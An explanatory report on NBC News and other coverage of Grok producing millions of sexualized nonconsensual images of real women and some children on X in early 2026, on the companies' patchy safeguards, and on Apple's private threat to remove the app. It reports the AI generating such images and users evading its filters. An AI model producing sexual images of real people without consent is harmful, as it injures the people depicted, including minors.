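# David Ingram's NBC News reporting on sexual deepfakes

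## What Ingram covered and what counts as a sexual deepfake

David Ingram is a technology reporter at NBC News in San Francisco who covers Elon Musk's companies, among other subjects. One of them, xAI, makes Grok, a chatbot and image generator available on the social network X and through a separate app and website. In late December 2025, large numbers of X users began asking Grok to undress women and children in photographs, and within two weeks it had posted millions of sexualized images. NBC News reported on the images and the responses from X, xAI and others. The story most clearly attributable to Ingram is an April 2026 scoop that Apple had privately threatened to remove Grok from its App Store.

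Ingram came to the subject from business and legal reporting. *NBC News hires Ingram as tech reporter* (Roush, 2018) includes NBC News Digital's memo announcing the hire. At the time, Ingram covered Facebook, Twitter, Snapchat and the business of social media for Reuters in San Francisco. Talking Biz News had reported his appointment to that post in *Reuters names Ingram its Facebook reporter*. Earlier, he covered white-collar crime and legal affairs for Reuters in New York and Washington, Capitol Hill for Legal Times, and North Carolina politics for two newspapers in that state.

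### The terms

A sexual deepfake is an AI-made or AI-altered image or video that shows a real person in a sexual way without their consent. It is a form of nonconsensual intimate imagery, which also includes real nude or sexual pictures made or shared without consent. Sexual imagery of minors, including AI-altered pictures of identifiable children, is child sexual abuse material (CSAM).

Tools for making sexual deepfakes differ in what they start from. A face-swap app puts one person's face on another person's body. In *Deepfake Abuse is a Crisis* (The Nation, 2024), Kat Tenbarge, who previously covered the subject for NBC News, described a Twitch streamer with a past eating disorder who saw her face on a different woman's body and began to question her own body. A nudify app turns a photo of a clothed person into a nude or sexual image. Kolina Koltai of the investigative site Bellingcat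 told PBS that the name comes from the simplest case, digitally removing the clothing from a real photo, and that some services can make a pornographic picture or video from a face alone. Image generators can also work from a text prompt without a photo. Tenbarge said that the fake pictures of Taylor Swift that spread on X in January 2024 were made this way and drew more than 40 million views before they came down.

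Tenbarge traced the practice to Reddit and 4chan between 2016 and 2018, when the targets were mostly celebrities. She said it became mainstream in January 2023, when a Twitch streamer accidentally showed viewers a browser tab with deepfakes of his colleagues. Traffic to the site in that tab rose every month, and by her account people made more deepfakes in 2023 than in all earlier years combined.

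### The bikini case

Much of what Grok posted in January 2026 showed women in bikinis or underwear, and terms developed around nudity don't fit those pictures well. *From Celebrities to Anyone* (2026), a study of AI nudification on 4chan, defines the practice as making "sexually explicit depictions of real individuals without their consent." A picture of a woman in a bikini is not obviously explicit, and many people post such pictures of themselves.

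Nudity is still a poor test, as one victim's account shows. Maddie, a 23-year-old pre-med student, had posted a photo of herself and her boyfriend at a bar. One stranger asked Grok to remove the boyfriend and put her in a bikini, and a second asked it to replace the bikini with dental floss, according to a Bloomberg report published in The Star as *Musk’s Grok AI generated thousands of undressed images per hour on X* (2026). A rule against only full nudity would allow the first picture and might allow the second. *Is Grok Still Being Used to Create Nonconsensual Sexual Images* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) cites an analysis by the newsletter Garbage Day, which found that from about 20 December a growing number of users got Grok to produce scantily clad images and then told it to make the clothes transparent. NBC News, as quoted in The Nation (2026), described requests for transparent underwear as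 "effectively making them nude."

Some bikini pictures plainly fall outside the definition, such as one Musk shared of himself. By the second week of January, adult-content creators were asking Grok to undress their own photos to get attention, according to Indicator's *Grok’s mass undressing event isn’t an aberration. It’s the new normal*.

US law is less clear. The Take It Down Act of 2025 criminalizes publishing nonconsensual intimate imagery and requires platforms to remove it within 48 hours of notice. Indicator doubted that bikini pictures would be eligible for removal, but Senator Ted Cruz, the law's co-sponsor, called many of the Grok posts a clear violation of it. Eight senators, possibly including Cruz, wrote to X and other AI companies on 13 January to ask specifically about "bikini" and "non-nude" images, according to The National Law Review's *35 State AGs Raise Concerns About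 Deepfakes with xAI* (2026).

The more useful test is what the edit did to the person. If someone uses software to replace a real woman's ordinary clothes with a bikini for strangers to look at, without her consent, the result shows her in a sexual way and counts as a sexual deepfake. Maddie's pictures meet this test, but Musk's does not. The test is probably broader than the criminal law, and it leaves some cases in doubt, such as a picture that puts a politician in swimwear as a joke.

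### Grok on X, to 8 January 2026

Grok could make sexual images well before December. In 2025 xAI launched Grok Imagine, an image and video generator with a "spicy mode" for adult content, and on 15 August a coalition of fifteen groups asked authorities to investigate it. The coalition's leader renewed that request in Consumer Federation of America's *Renewed and Updated Request for Investigation and Enforcement into Grok* (2026), pointing out that the earlier product had been a standalone app that made it somewhat harder to use real photos.

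The feature on X removed most of that friction. Harrison Dupré writes that Musk announced it on 24 December, while Truthdig's *Legal Loopholes and Embrace of AI* dates the launch to 29 December. A user could reply to a photo on X, tag Grok and type an instruction such as "put her in a bikini." Grok then generated the altered picture and posted it as a public reply. This did not require the consent or knowledge of the person who had posted the photo.

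Use of Grok to make images rose after 31 December, when Musk posted the picture of himself in a bikini and another of a SpaceX rocket with a woman's undressed body superimposed on it. In a New York Times analysis, *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026) counted 311,762 Grok images in the nine days before those posts and more than 4.4 million in the nine days that began with them, a fourteenfold increase.

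Paul Bouchaud of the nonprofit AI Forensics collected 50,000 posts that mentioned Grok between 25 December and 1 January. *Grok Unleashed* (Bouchaud, 2026) reports that 95.3 percent of them were replies, and that in 97.5 percent of cases the person replying had not written the original post. Those percentages cover all mentions, including ordinary questions; at least a quarter were requests for images. Only 6 percent of the images in a separate sample showed public figures, so Bouchaud concluded that most of the people in them were probably ordinary users or minor influencers.

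Riana Pfefferkorn, a policy researcher at Stanford, told Truthdig that with earlier nudify apps, which she dates to 2017 or before, an abuser had to find an app, leave the social network to make the image, download it and then come back to share it. Grok made and published the image in one step, and it put the image in the victim's own replies, where she was sure to see it. Carrie Goldberg, a lawyer who specializes in online sex crimes, similarly told Bloomberg that Grok was free and had a built-in distribution system.

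Some people already making sexual deepfakes disliked the publicity. Indicator relayed a Telegram user's complaint, first reported by 404 Media, that requests under women's posts would ruin Grok for everyone and belonged in private groups. Wired found that people had also used Google's and OpenAI's chatbots to make nonconsensual sexualized images, though Brandie Nonnecke of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation told Bloomberg that those companies were making a good-faith effort to prevent it.

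Musk first reacted publicly on 2 January, with a laughing emoji. The next day he wrote that anyone who used Grok to make illegal content would face the same consequences as someone who uploaded such content. The Times dates the first of several restrictions to 8 January, when X limited Grok's image creation on its platform to paying customers.

### How many images

Genevieve Oh, a social media and deepfake researcher, produced the first widely quoted figure. She counted about 6,700 sexually suggestive or nudifying images an hour posted by Grok's account over 24 hours on 5 and 6 January. Two larger estimates followed on 22 January, one from the Times and one from the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a nonprofit that studies online abuse and disinformation. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* repeats the Center's figures.

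| Estimate | Period | Method | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oh, in The Star | 24 hours, 5–6 January | Analysis of images posted by Grok's account | About 6,700 sexualized images an hour |
| The New York Times, by Conger and colleagues | 31 December–8 January | Two AI models run on 525,000 images, with manual checks of a selection | At least 1.8 million images of women, 41% of 4.4 million |
| Center for Countering Digital Hate, in The Decoder | 29 December–8 January | AI-assisted analysis of 20,000 random images | About 3 million images, 65% of 4.6 million; about 23,000 appear to show children |

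The Times and the Center began from nearly the same total, so the Center's two extra days explain little of the gap between them. The Center's 65 percent, applied to the Times's 4.4 million images, would still give about 2.9 million. The gap comes from what each group counted. The Times looked only for sexualized images of women and described its estimate as conservative. The Center included men and children, and its definition, quoted in Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images*, covers any photorealistic picture of a person in underwear, swimwear or similarly revealing clothing, so a picture of a man in swimming trunks could qualify.

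Bouchaud's figures fit this explanation. In a sample of 20,000 Grok images from 25 December to 1 January, 53 percent contained people in minimal attire, and 81 percent of those were of people who appeared to be women. That is about 43 percent of the whole sample, close to the Times's 41 percent, although most of Bouchaud's sample predates the surge.

Oh's count is harder to reconcile with the others. It comes to about 161,000 images a day, against averages of 200,000 for the Times and 273,000 for the Center. Yet Oh also calculated that 85 percent of Grok's images were sexualized, a much higher share than either group found. If that share held for the same 24 hours, Oh's data included only about 7,900 Grok images of all kinds an hour, while the Times's total works out to more than 20,000 an hour. Oh may have captured fewer of Grok's posts, or Grok may have posted less than usual that day.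 Bloomberg's article does not explain how Oh collected or classified the images. Indicator later misreported Oh's hourly figure of 6,700 as the total for the whole 24 hours.

Comparisons with older sites also need care. Bloomberg reported that the other top five websites "averaged" 79 new undressing images an hour, which could mean 79 in total or 79 each. Grok's rate was about 85 times their combined rate if 79 was the total, and 17 times if it was the figure for each site. Conger and colleagues instead compared Grok with the forum Mr. Deepfakes, which hosted 43,000 sexual deepfake videos of 3,800 people at its peak in 2023. Those videos had built up over years, while Grok's images were mostly quick edits. Private nudify apps do not publish their output, so nobody can count it in the same way.

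The figure for children is based on 101 images in the Center's sample of 20,000. Sampling error alone would put the total between about 19,000 and 28,000, not counting mistakes in judging age from a picture. Bouchaud used Google's Gemini model to estimate ages and found that 2 percent of images showed someone who looked 18 or younger. A manual check of that group found 30 images of young women or girls in minimal attire, some of them very young. That is a rate of 0.15 percent, compared with the Center's 0.5 percent, but Bouchaud's figure covers an earlier period and uses a narrower description.

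None of these studies counted sexual deepfakes in the strict sense, because none established whether the people shown had consented. AFP's *Musk's Grok created three million sexualized images, research says* (2026) noted that the Center did not say how many of its three million images were made without consent. According to Engadget, the Center also did not look at the prompts, so its total includes both edits of real photos and pictures of invented people. Conger and colleagues call the images nonconsensual, but their two models could detect only women and sexual content. Bouchaud found that strangers wrote nearly all the replies, which suggests that a large share of the images were nonconsensual but does not show how many. The totals also leave out anything people made privately on Grok's app and website.

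### The NBC stories and their bylines

NBC News had covered sexual deepfakes for years before Grok's surge, and Tenbarge did much of that reporting. Some of the 2026 stories can be attributed to Ingram more firmly than others.

- Around 5 January, Ashley St. Clair, a conservative commentator and the mother of one of Musk's children, told NBC News and other outlets that Grok users had targeted her with sexual deepfakes. Harrison Dupré mentions the interview without naming the NBC reporter.
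- By 14 January, NBC News had reported the requests for transparent underwear. The Nation credits the network alone, and the passage may come from the story listed next.
- On 9 January, NBC News published *Elon Musk's X limits some sexual deepfakes after backlash, but xAI's Grok still makes them*. The byline appears to be a joint one, with Ingram alongside Kevin Collier, Ben Goggin and Bruna Horvath, but there is no independent confirmation of it, and the safer credit is NBC News.
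- In April, NBC News published a review of Grok. Its byline is also unconfirmed.
- The April story about Apple's threat is Ingram's. Both Ingram and an NBC colleague identified it that way in their own posts.

No article by Ingram on deepfakes in schools or on advertising for nudify apps has come to light.

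## Whether X and xAI kept their promises on Grok

X and xAI added safeguards to Grok in January 2026, and sexual deepfakes on X became much less common. But journalists kept finding them, and by June the companies had not shown a Canadian regulator how well the safeguards worked.

The companies' promises involve three claims: that a safeguard exists, that it covers every way of using Grok, and that it works. Grok had safeguards before the surge, but they failed. The Privacy Commissioner of Canada (2026), in *Commissioner-initiated complaints concerning X Corp.’s and X.AI LLC’s compliance with PIPEDA*, examined both companies under the country's private-sector privacy law. xAI told the commissioner that it had been filtering requests and outputs, checking lists of known CSAM and forbidding pornographic depictions of people, but Grok still produced millions of sexualized images. xAI's own privacy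 assessment had rated the periodic generation of sexual deepfakes as a "low" risk.

A separate problem is that people can reach Grok in three ways, and xAI gave the commissioner different dates for blocking sexual deepfakes across them.

| Way of using Grok | Who can see the image | When xAI says the block began |
|---|---|---|
| The @Grok account, which replies to posts on X | Anyone who can see the thread | 8 January |
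| Grok on X, a chatbot built into the network | Only the user, unless they share a link | 14 January |
| The separate app and website | Only the user, unless they share a link | 14 January |

These routes overlap. By the commissioner's account, people had been able to ask the @Grok account to edit images since about April 2025. In late December, X added an "Edit Image" button to pictures, which sent users to Grok's website to make the change. They could then post the result on X.

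### The January restrictions

X first restricted image generation through the @Grok account to paying users, on 8 January or, according to some reports, 9 January. Harrison Dupré reported that subscribers could still use it to undress people in images, and that Grok's website was still making more graphic images for free, as Wired had found. NBC News drew the same contrast between X and Grok in its 9 January headline.

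xAI later told the commissioner that on 8 January it had also stopped the @Grok account from fulfilling requests for sexual deepfakes of identifiable people. That is hard to reconcile with the reports about subscribers, but there is some evidence for it. By 13–14 January, close to 10 percent of the Grok images that AI Forensics sampled showed people in minimal attire, down from 53 percent in its earlier sample. A paywall would reduce the number of images without necessarily changing the share that were sexual. xAI had probably changed its filters too, although the bad publicity may also have changed what users asked for.

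On 14 January X announced that the @Grok account would no longer edit pictures of real people to put them in revealing clothing. DW reported that this applied to all users, including paid subscribers. X also said it would "geoblock" the generation of images of real people in bikinis, underwear and similar clothing, refusing requests only in places where such images are illegal.

The geoblock offered little protection in places with weak laws. *Undressed Images Spur Regulators* notes that people typically read "intimate" imagery in the US Take It Down Act to mean nudity, so the geoblock may not have covered bikini pictures in the US. The British online-safety charity SWGfL welcomed any step that reduced harm, but objected in *Grok Restricts Undressing Features But Only Where It Is Deemed Illegal* that victims still had to rely on "reactive platform safeguards" instead of enforceable laws.

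Some coverage made the promise sound broader than it was. Bloomberg Government's *XAI Blocks Grok From Making Sexualized Images of Real People* (2026) described xAI as disabling people's ability to make such images with its chatbot, but X's commitment on edits concerned the Grok account on X. Harrison Dupré writes that on 15 January Wired, Bellingcat and The Verge reported that the separate app and website were still producing photorealistic nude images of real people. Those reports are consistent with the wording of X's commitment, but they contradict xAI's account to the commissioner unless the new block was in place and failing.

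Tests over the next few weeks found more failures. A male reporter at The Verge uploaded photos of himself, and Grok undressed him for free on the app, on the website and through the chatbot on X. The website did not require an account, according to Engadget's *Grok, which maybe stopped undressing women without their consent, still undresses men* (2026). The reporter had agreed to the edits, so the results were not sexual deepfakes, but neither X nor xAI checks whether the person in a photo has consented. Reuters also found in early February that Grok would still make nude deepfakes, Social Media Today reported.

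### NBC's April review

In April NBC News reviewed public posts on X from the previous month and found dozens of AI-generated sexual images and videos of real people. The National Center on Sexual Exploitation (NCOSE, 2026), an American advocacy group, quoted NBC as saying that Grok had put women in "more revealing clothing," such as towels, sports bras and bunny costumes. Many of the women were pop stars or actors.

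NBC also reported that the volume of images had decreased significantly since January, although a subset of users could still get around the restrictions, according to the technology site 9to5Mac. Asma also mentions a decrease when summarizing NBC's reporting in *Apple warned xAI to fix Grok deepfakes or risk App Store removal*. Neither account gives a figure for the decrease.

Dozens of examples prove that the safeguards sometimes failed, but calculating a failure rate would require knowing how many similar requests Grok refused. A search of public posts also misses anything that people made on the app or website and kept private.

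The review may have missed many ordinary victims too. Reporters can recognize a pop star, but it is much harder to establish that a picture of a stranger shows a real person. In the AI Forensics sample described earlier, only 6 percent of images showed public figures. By April users may have turned from ordinary women to celebrities, or celebrities may have been easier for NBC to find.

It is also unclear which version of Grok made the pictures. Someone could have made an image on the Grok website and uploaded it to X. In that case, xAI's safeguards failed, but X may have kept its January commitment about the @Grok account. When Apple reviewed the two apps, it similarly decided that X had largely fixed its violations but the Grok app had not, according to MacTech's *Apple threatened to remove Grok from the App Store over sexualized deepfakes* (2026).

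In March, X told the Canadian commissioner that its measures had cut "unwanted sexual content violations by Grok" by about half. The commissioner replied that it was unclear what total had been halved. X also said that by 6 March it had removed 126 posts containing CSAM or nonconsensual intimate imagery after reports from users in Canada. That number depends on what people noticed and reported, so it is a poor measure of how much of this material Grok made. xAI provided no comparable count for its app and website, saying it had no reliable way to produce one.

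### The companies' case

In response to NBC's April report, X's safety team said that the company bans explicit deepfakes made without consent and forbids "using our tools to undress real people," according to IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge*. Asma adds that xAI said it was still using monitoring systems and model updates to limit misuse. These statements don't show how often the safeguards work.

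The companies attribute the failures to people who deliberately evade the rules. In January Musk challenged users to break Grok's image moderation, and several quickly did. He blamed "adversarial hacking" and promised immediate fixes, according to an NPR transcript published by Stanford's Center for Internet and Society. In the same broadcast, Riana Pfefferkorn agreed that motivated users will keep looking for requests that a filter's designers did not anticipate. A Social Media Today article said that probably no company could prevent such misuse entirely, but that xAI could be doing more.

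This is a reasonable defense against a demand for perfection, but it doesn't explain why Grok did worse than its competitors. Wired tried problematic requests on other chatbots in June, and ChatGPT, Meta AI and Claude refused them. Google's Gemini refused one and fulfilled another.

Part of the difference comes from a choice about what Grok should allow. Musk has said it is meant to permit upper-body nudity of imaginary adults, as in an R-rated film. Grok therefore has to distinguish real people from invented ones, which is harder than refusing all nudity.

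xAI presented its work on child protection in more detail. On 22 April Fernández (2026), the company's head of government affairs for the Americas, replied to a letter from Senator Chuck Grassley, who chairs the Senate Judiciary Committee. Fernández wrote that xAI had "zero tolerance for child sexual exploitation" and was monitoring public interactions with Grok. He said the company had sent more than 135,000 reports to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), which collects tips about child abuse, in 2025. It had already sent more than 127,000 in 2026.

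That is about three times the daily rate of 2025. The increase could reflect better detection or more abuse. Fernández also acknowledged that NCMEC had complained in late 2025 about missing details. He wrote that by 10 January xAI had resubmitted fuller reports on 28,255 users, and that every report filed in 2026 included the additional information.

In November, Harrison Dupré (2026) gave a less favorable picture in *X Seems Legitimately Shaken by These Child Sex Allegations*, reporting that NCMEC had said more than 90 percent of xAI's reports were useless because they lacked key information. The two accounts conflict unless NCMEC was describing reports from before the change. Fernández's letter does not mention deepfakes of adults, but he was answering a letter about children, so the omission is weak evidence of xAI's position on them.

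Musk has maintained since 3 January that users are responsible for illegal content. When the Canadian commissioner asked about consent, X and xAI made a broader version of that argument. They said that users "bear primary responsibility" for what they generate and that the person who types the request, not xAI, uses the victim's personal information. The commissioner rejected this because, although users supply the requests and photos, X and xAI collect them, and they built and host the tool for commercial purposes.

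A person who asks for a sexual deepfake of a stranger is responsible for that choice, and xAI acted on this view in July when it sued a Grok user. Moon (2026), in *xAI sues Grok user for generating nonconsensual sexualized deepfakes*, reported that the images in the case showed both adults and children. But xAI is still responsible for deciding what to release and how carefully to test it.

Rankin (2026) reported in *States sue Musk companies over flood of sexualized images* that two state attorneys general filed lawsuits on 23 November accusing Musk's companies of avoiding safeguards when they designed and launched Grok. X replied that people had made the sexualized material by deliberately violating its terms and working "aggressively to circumvent our safeguards." It said it had "acted promptly" to tighten protections and that offenders should be prosecuted.

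The word "promptly" overstates how quickly the companies acted. They told the Canadian commissioner that they learned of the problem and began their crisis response on 28 December. By their own dates, the first technical restrictions took 11 days, and the block on the chatbot inside X and on the separate app and website took 17. The commissioner called the response "insufficient and untimely."

### Checks from June onward

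The commissioner published those findings on 11 June. By then xAI had described further measures, including better detection of requests to alter clothing and a ban on image generation by nonpaying users in one part of its app and website. The commissioner accepted that the companies had added layers of protection but found that they had not shown that these worked. The companies refused a recommendation to suspend Grok's image generator until they could show this. They committed to annual independent audits and quarterly reports with statistics, which could provide the evidence that outside reviews lack.

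That month Wired examined hundreds of public links to creations on Grok's website and found dozens of nonconsensual, highly sexualized images and videos of celebrities and a member of Congress. Some were animated, and others were photorealistic. According to IBTimes UK, xAI and X did not respond to Wired's questions, but the material disappeared from Grok's website soon afterward and X took down posts that linked to it.

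Wired showed that xAI was hosting sexual deepfakes five months after the company announced its restrictions. It is less certain when users made each one, because the site hides timestamps. Some links had appeared on X only days earlier, but a recent post can link to an older image. The site keeps creations private by default, so the public links were probably a small part of what people had made.

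Wired also reported some evidence in the companies' favor. Researchers told the magazine that filters added since January appeared to have reduced "undress" images of real people, and fewer were appearing on X. Users of Reddit and deepfake forums were complaining about the tighter moderation. Henry Ajder, who has studied deepfakes for nearly a decade, acknowledged some changes but said Grok still fell short of other mainstream tools.

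Some images on X had meanwhile become harder to recognize as fakes. In August, *Subtlefakes* (Maiberg, 2026) described photos of celebrities altered to make a red-carpet dress more revealing or to exaggerate a woman's body, as well as invented gym selfies. The actor Xochitl Gomez publicly compared real photos of herself with versions in which someone had changed her pose. Maiberg, who regularly reports on AI images for 404 Media, thought he would not have spotted such fakes while scrolling.

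Most of the pictures came from verified accounts that sought attention on X, which pays users whose posts draw enough views. The pictures are evidence about X's moderation, but they count against Grok only where someone can establish that Grok made them. They also make the apparent improvement since January less certain, because a reviewer looking for obvious sexual deepfakes would miss pictures like these.

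## Apple's private threat to remove Grok, and app-store enforcement

Apple could keep xAI's app out of the App Store, a power that the journalists and researchers reporting on Grok's failed safeguards did not have. In January 2026, Apple privately rejected new versions of Grok and warned that it might remove the app. The public learned of this in mid-April, when Ingram reported on a letter Apple had sent to three US senators.

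### What an app store can do

Apple reviews every app and its new versions before offering them in the App Store. It can reject a version, ask for changes, remove the app or expel the developer from the program that lets companies publish there. In most countries iPhone owners have no other ordinary way to install apps, although Apple's *App Review Guidelines* list exceptions for the European Union and Japan. Google has similar powers over its Play Store, but Android users can also get apps elsewhere.

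Neither company controls everything a chatbot does. Grok makes its images on xAI's servers, so xAI can tighten or loosen a filter without submitting a new version of the app. Anyone can also open Grok's website in a phone's browser.

Apple's rules leave it a lot of room for judgment. As of April, they banned pornography, which Apple defined narrowly as explicit sexual material meant to arouse, so many of Grok's bikini pictures probably fell outside that definition. But the rules also banned content that is "offensive," "upsetting" or "just plain creepy," and they required apps with user-generated content to filter objectionable material, respond to complaints and block abusive users.

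Apple also reserved the right to remove an app without notice if people used it "primarily" for pornography or "objectification of real people." It would be hard to show that this was the main use of X, or even of Grok. Apple therefore had good reason to find a violation, but its rules did not require it to remove either app.

### The senators' letter

On 9 January, Democratic Senators Ron Wyden, Ed Markey and Ben Ray Luján sent a letter asking Apple chief executive Tim Cook and Google chief executive Sundar Pichai to remove X and Grok from their app stores until X dealt with its violations. Satter of Reuters credited NBC News with reporting the letter first.

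The senators based their argument on the stores' own rules. They pointed out, in a passage that Gruber (2026) quoted on his technology blog, Daring Fireball, that Google requires apps to prohibit content that "facilitates the exploitation or abuse of children" and threatens violators with "immediate removal." They also cited Apple's ban on offensive and creepy content. xAI already had rules and filters against CSAM, so the argument about Google's policy depended on whether a store should judge an app by its rules or by how well it enforces them.

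Apple and Google have long claimed, including in court, that using an app store is safer than downloading apps directly. The senators also wrote that doing nothing about X would undermine that claim and "make a mockery of your moderation practices," according to *Wyden, Markey and Lujan Urge Apple and Google to Remove X*, a press release from Wyden's office.

Wyden's office added that both companies had quickly removed apps that let people lawfully report immigration enforcement, after pressure from the Department of Homeland Security. This suggests that the companies can act fast when they want to, though it doesn't settle what they should have done about Grok.

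On 14 January, advocacy groups also asked Google to ban Grok and X from the Play Store. In an open letter to Pichai, UltraViolet's *Coalition of 28 Digital Rights, Child Safety, and Women's Rights Organizations Call* (2026), they argued that Grok's images were criminal and directly violated Google's content policy.

Google did not immediately respond to Reuters about the senators' letter, and no later reply appears to have become public. Both apps were still in both stores when the Tech Transparency Project, a US watchdog group, published *Nudify Apps Widely Available in Apple and Google App Stores* on 27 January. Google may have pressed xAI privately, as Apple did, but there is no public evidence of it.

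### Apple's account

Apple replied to the senators on 30 January, according to The Next Web's *Apple secretly threatened to pull Grok from the App Store*. The senators had asked for an answer by 23 January, as MacRumors' *U.S. Senators Ask Apple and Google to Remove X and Grok Apps* (2026) reported. The reply stayed out of public view until NBC News obtained it. As news sites summarized and quoted it, Apple described the following steps:

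1. After receiving complaints and seeing news coverage, Apple contacted the teams behind X and Grok. It found both apps in violation of its guidelines and told the developers to come up with a plan for better content moderation.
2. The developers submitted an update, which Apple rejected because the changes were inadequate.
3. The developers submitted revised versions of both apps. Apple decided that X had "substantially resolved its violations" but that Grok "remained out of compliance." It rejected the Grok version and warned that without further changes "the app could be removed from the App Store."
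4. After more discussions and more changes, Apple concluded that Grok had "substantially improved" and approved its latest version.

9to5Mac reported that the first rejected update was for the Grok app. If so, Apple rejected Grok twice and approved it on the third attempt or later, which conflicts with The Next Web's subheading that a second submission passed.

Apple did not date these steps in the passages that news sites quoted, but it must have completed them all by 30 January, when it described them to the senators. Ingram's report, which disclosed the pressure on xAI, came about ten weeks later, so it could not have caused that pressure.

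MacRumors' *Apple Threatened to Pull Grok From App Store Over Sexualized Images* called Apple "the instigator of the changes" to Grok in January, which Apple did not claim in the quoted passages. The description is doubtful for at least the earliest change. X limited image generation to paying customers on about 8 January, a day before the senators wrote, and it had told Canada's privacy commissioner that its crisis response began on 28 December. Apple may have contacted X before the senators wrote, but nobody has published a date for that contact.

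X and xAI also faced pressure from governments and regulators. The Tech Transparency Project noted that the British media regulator Ofcom, the European Commission and California's attorney general had opened investigations, and Indonesia had blocked Grok. 9to5Mac and The Next Web made the more modest claim that Apple's demands help explain the confusing series of restrictions that X and xAI announced that month. This is plausible, because companies responding to repeated rejections would probably make changes piecemeal.

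Apple found that X had improved more than Grok. This is consistent with tests in mid-January, in which journalists still got nude images of real people from Grok's separate app and website.

X's statement after the NBC report, in the text that MacRumors published, did not mention Apple or dispute Apple's account.

### Whether a private threat was enough

MacTech wrote that "sadly, the tech giant didn't remove the app." The argument for removal is that people were being harmed while Apple negotiated. Removal would have stopped new downloads at once and shown the public how seriously Apple took the violations.

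Removing Grok from the App Store would mainly have put commercial pressure on xAI, as the threat of removal did. It would have done less to stop the images directly, because people could still have used X and Grok on the web, on Android phones or on iPhones that already had the apps. In a later investigation, *How Apple and Google Make It Easy for Kids to Access Nudify* (2026), the Tech Transparency Project found that nudify apps kept working on its test phones after the stores removed them.

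The best evidence that Apple's threat worked is that xAI made further changes to Grok afterward. But neither company appears to have said what those changes were, and they did not solve the problem. In early February, Reuters found that Grok still produced sexualized images despite warnings that the people shown had not consented, and NBC News was finding new sexual images of real people in April. Apple's phrase "substantially improved" could equally describe a large reduction in such images or a filter that blocked only the most obvious requests.

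Apple's silence is harder to defend than its decision to keep Grok in the store. It could have announced in January that both apps violated its rules and still given the developers time to fix them. Victims and parents did not learn of its finding for more than two months, and nobody outside Apple could check its judgment that Grok had improved enough. Keeping quiet may have made xAI more willing to cooperate, but there is no evidence either way.

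In June Apple added a similar procedure to its rules for user-generated content. If Apple finds prohibited material, it will ask the developer to remove the material and provide a plan for better compliance. Depending on the response, Apple may remove the app until the developer shows improvement, and it can remove the app immediately for "egregious or repeated behavior." MacRumors' *Apple Updates App Store Guidelines With Stricter Rules for Low-Quality Apps* (2026) noted that Apple had threatened to remove Grok under the earlier version of this rule. The new wording makes the process more predictable, but MacRumors did not report any requirement that Apple tell the public when it uses the procedure.

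### Nudify and face-swap apps in the stores

Grok was one of many apps that could undress people. When the Tech Transparency Project searched the App Store for "nudify" in January, the top result was an ad for an image generator called Collart, and the first result that wasn't an ad was Grok.

The group tested dozens of apps from searches like this one and from a list that CNBC had shared. It used AI-generated pictures of clothed women so that no real person would be harmed. It prompted image and video generators to undress the women, and tried to use face-swap apps to put their faces on pictures of naked bodies. It concluded that 55 apps in Google's store and 47 in Apple's could depict women as nude, partly nude or in minimal clothing such as a bikini. Because 38 apps were in both stores, the total was 64.

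Many of these apps were presented as innocent. DreamFace, which Apple's store rated suitable for nine-year-olds, offered talking avatars and dance videos, but it also turned a picture of a woman in a sweater and jeans into a video of her dancing topless. RemakeFace advertised funny memes, but it also put a clothed woman's face on a topless body within seconds. An Android app for trying on outfits produced a nude image, blurred it with a warning of adult content, and then prompted the user to tap to see it.

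Safeguards could also differ between versions of the same app. WonderSnap's Android version removed a woman's top, while its iPhone version blocked that request but then allowed one to show her dancing in a bikini.

The analytics firm AppMagic estimated that people had downloaded the apps more than 705 million times and that the apps had earned $117 million. Apple and Google take up to 30 percent of in-app purchases, so their combined share could have been as much as $35 million. These figures cover all uses of the apps, including harmless edits, and nobody knows what portion was sexual.

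Apple and Google acted after the Tech Transparency Project and CNBC contacted them. Apple said it had removed 28 of the apps, though the group counted 27, and Google removed 31. Apple also warned other developers that it might remove their apps if they did not fix violations.

One MacRumors reader complained that Apple would have pulled a small developer's app first and asked for fixes afterward. Apple did remove more than half of the 47 apps while Grok stayed, but it also warned some lesser-known developers, as it had warned xAI. Apple could argue that it removed apps built for undressing people and gave general-purpose tools a chance to improve. That argument would be more convincing if Apple explained how it sorted the apps, since many of them also presented themselves as general-purpose tools.

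### Search, advertising and pressure from officials

In *Apple and Google Are Steering Users to Nudify Apps*, published in April, the Tech Transparency Project reported that both companies' app stores ran ads for nudify apps in some search results and that autocomplete suggested more search terms for finding them. This weakens any defense that the companies merely failed to notice a few bad apps, because their own systems were promoting them.

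Senator Jon Ossoff of Georgia wrote to Apple on 1 April, about two weeks before Ingram's scoop. His *Letter to Apple re Nudify Apps* (2026) described the harm to victims and quoted a middle school student who told reporters that classmates no longer felt safe coming to school after AI-made nudes of students circulated.

CBS News warned in August that people could use nudify apps to make an ordinary back-to-school photo X-rated (*AI "nudify" apps that can digitally undress any photo pose back-to-school risk*).

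San Francisco's city attorney, David Chiu, had by then taken a more forceful approach, sending Apple and Google cease-and-desist letters in July about 13 apps in their stores, according to Tate's *Apple and Google ordered by San Francisco attorney to take action* (2026). Chiu cited California laws against helping to make sexual deepfakes and wrote that the companies had kept processing payments for the apps after nearly a year of warnings. Apple told TechCrunch that it had removed three of the apps and was terminating their developers' accounts, according to InternetUA's *Apple та Google мають видаляти додатки для оголення зображень людей* (2026).

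### Apple's new rules and the apps that evade them

For its October investigation, the Tech Transparency Project set up two Apple and two Google accounts for a 13-year-old boy, with parental controls on one of each. It searched for 14 terms and tested the first 15 apps for each. By then, both stores blocked searches for "nudify," "undress," "deepnude" and "deepfake," but ordinary terms such as "face swap" still led to apps that could undress people. The accounts could access 135 such apps, and parental controls did not block them. The stores rely on developers' descriptions of their own apps to set age ratings, so an app with sexual features can easily be rated suitable for children.

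The group put total downloads of these apps at 5.5 billion, nearly eight times its January figure. Most of the increase probably comes from the wider search, which included terms like "AI photo editor" and would have picked up very popular apps. The increase is therefore not evidence that nudify apps grew eightfold in nine months.

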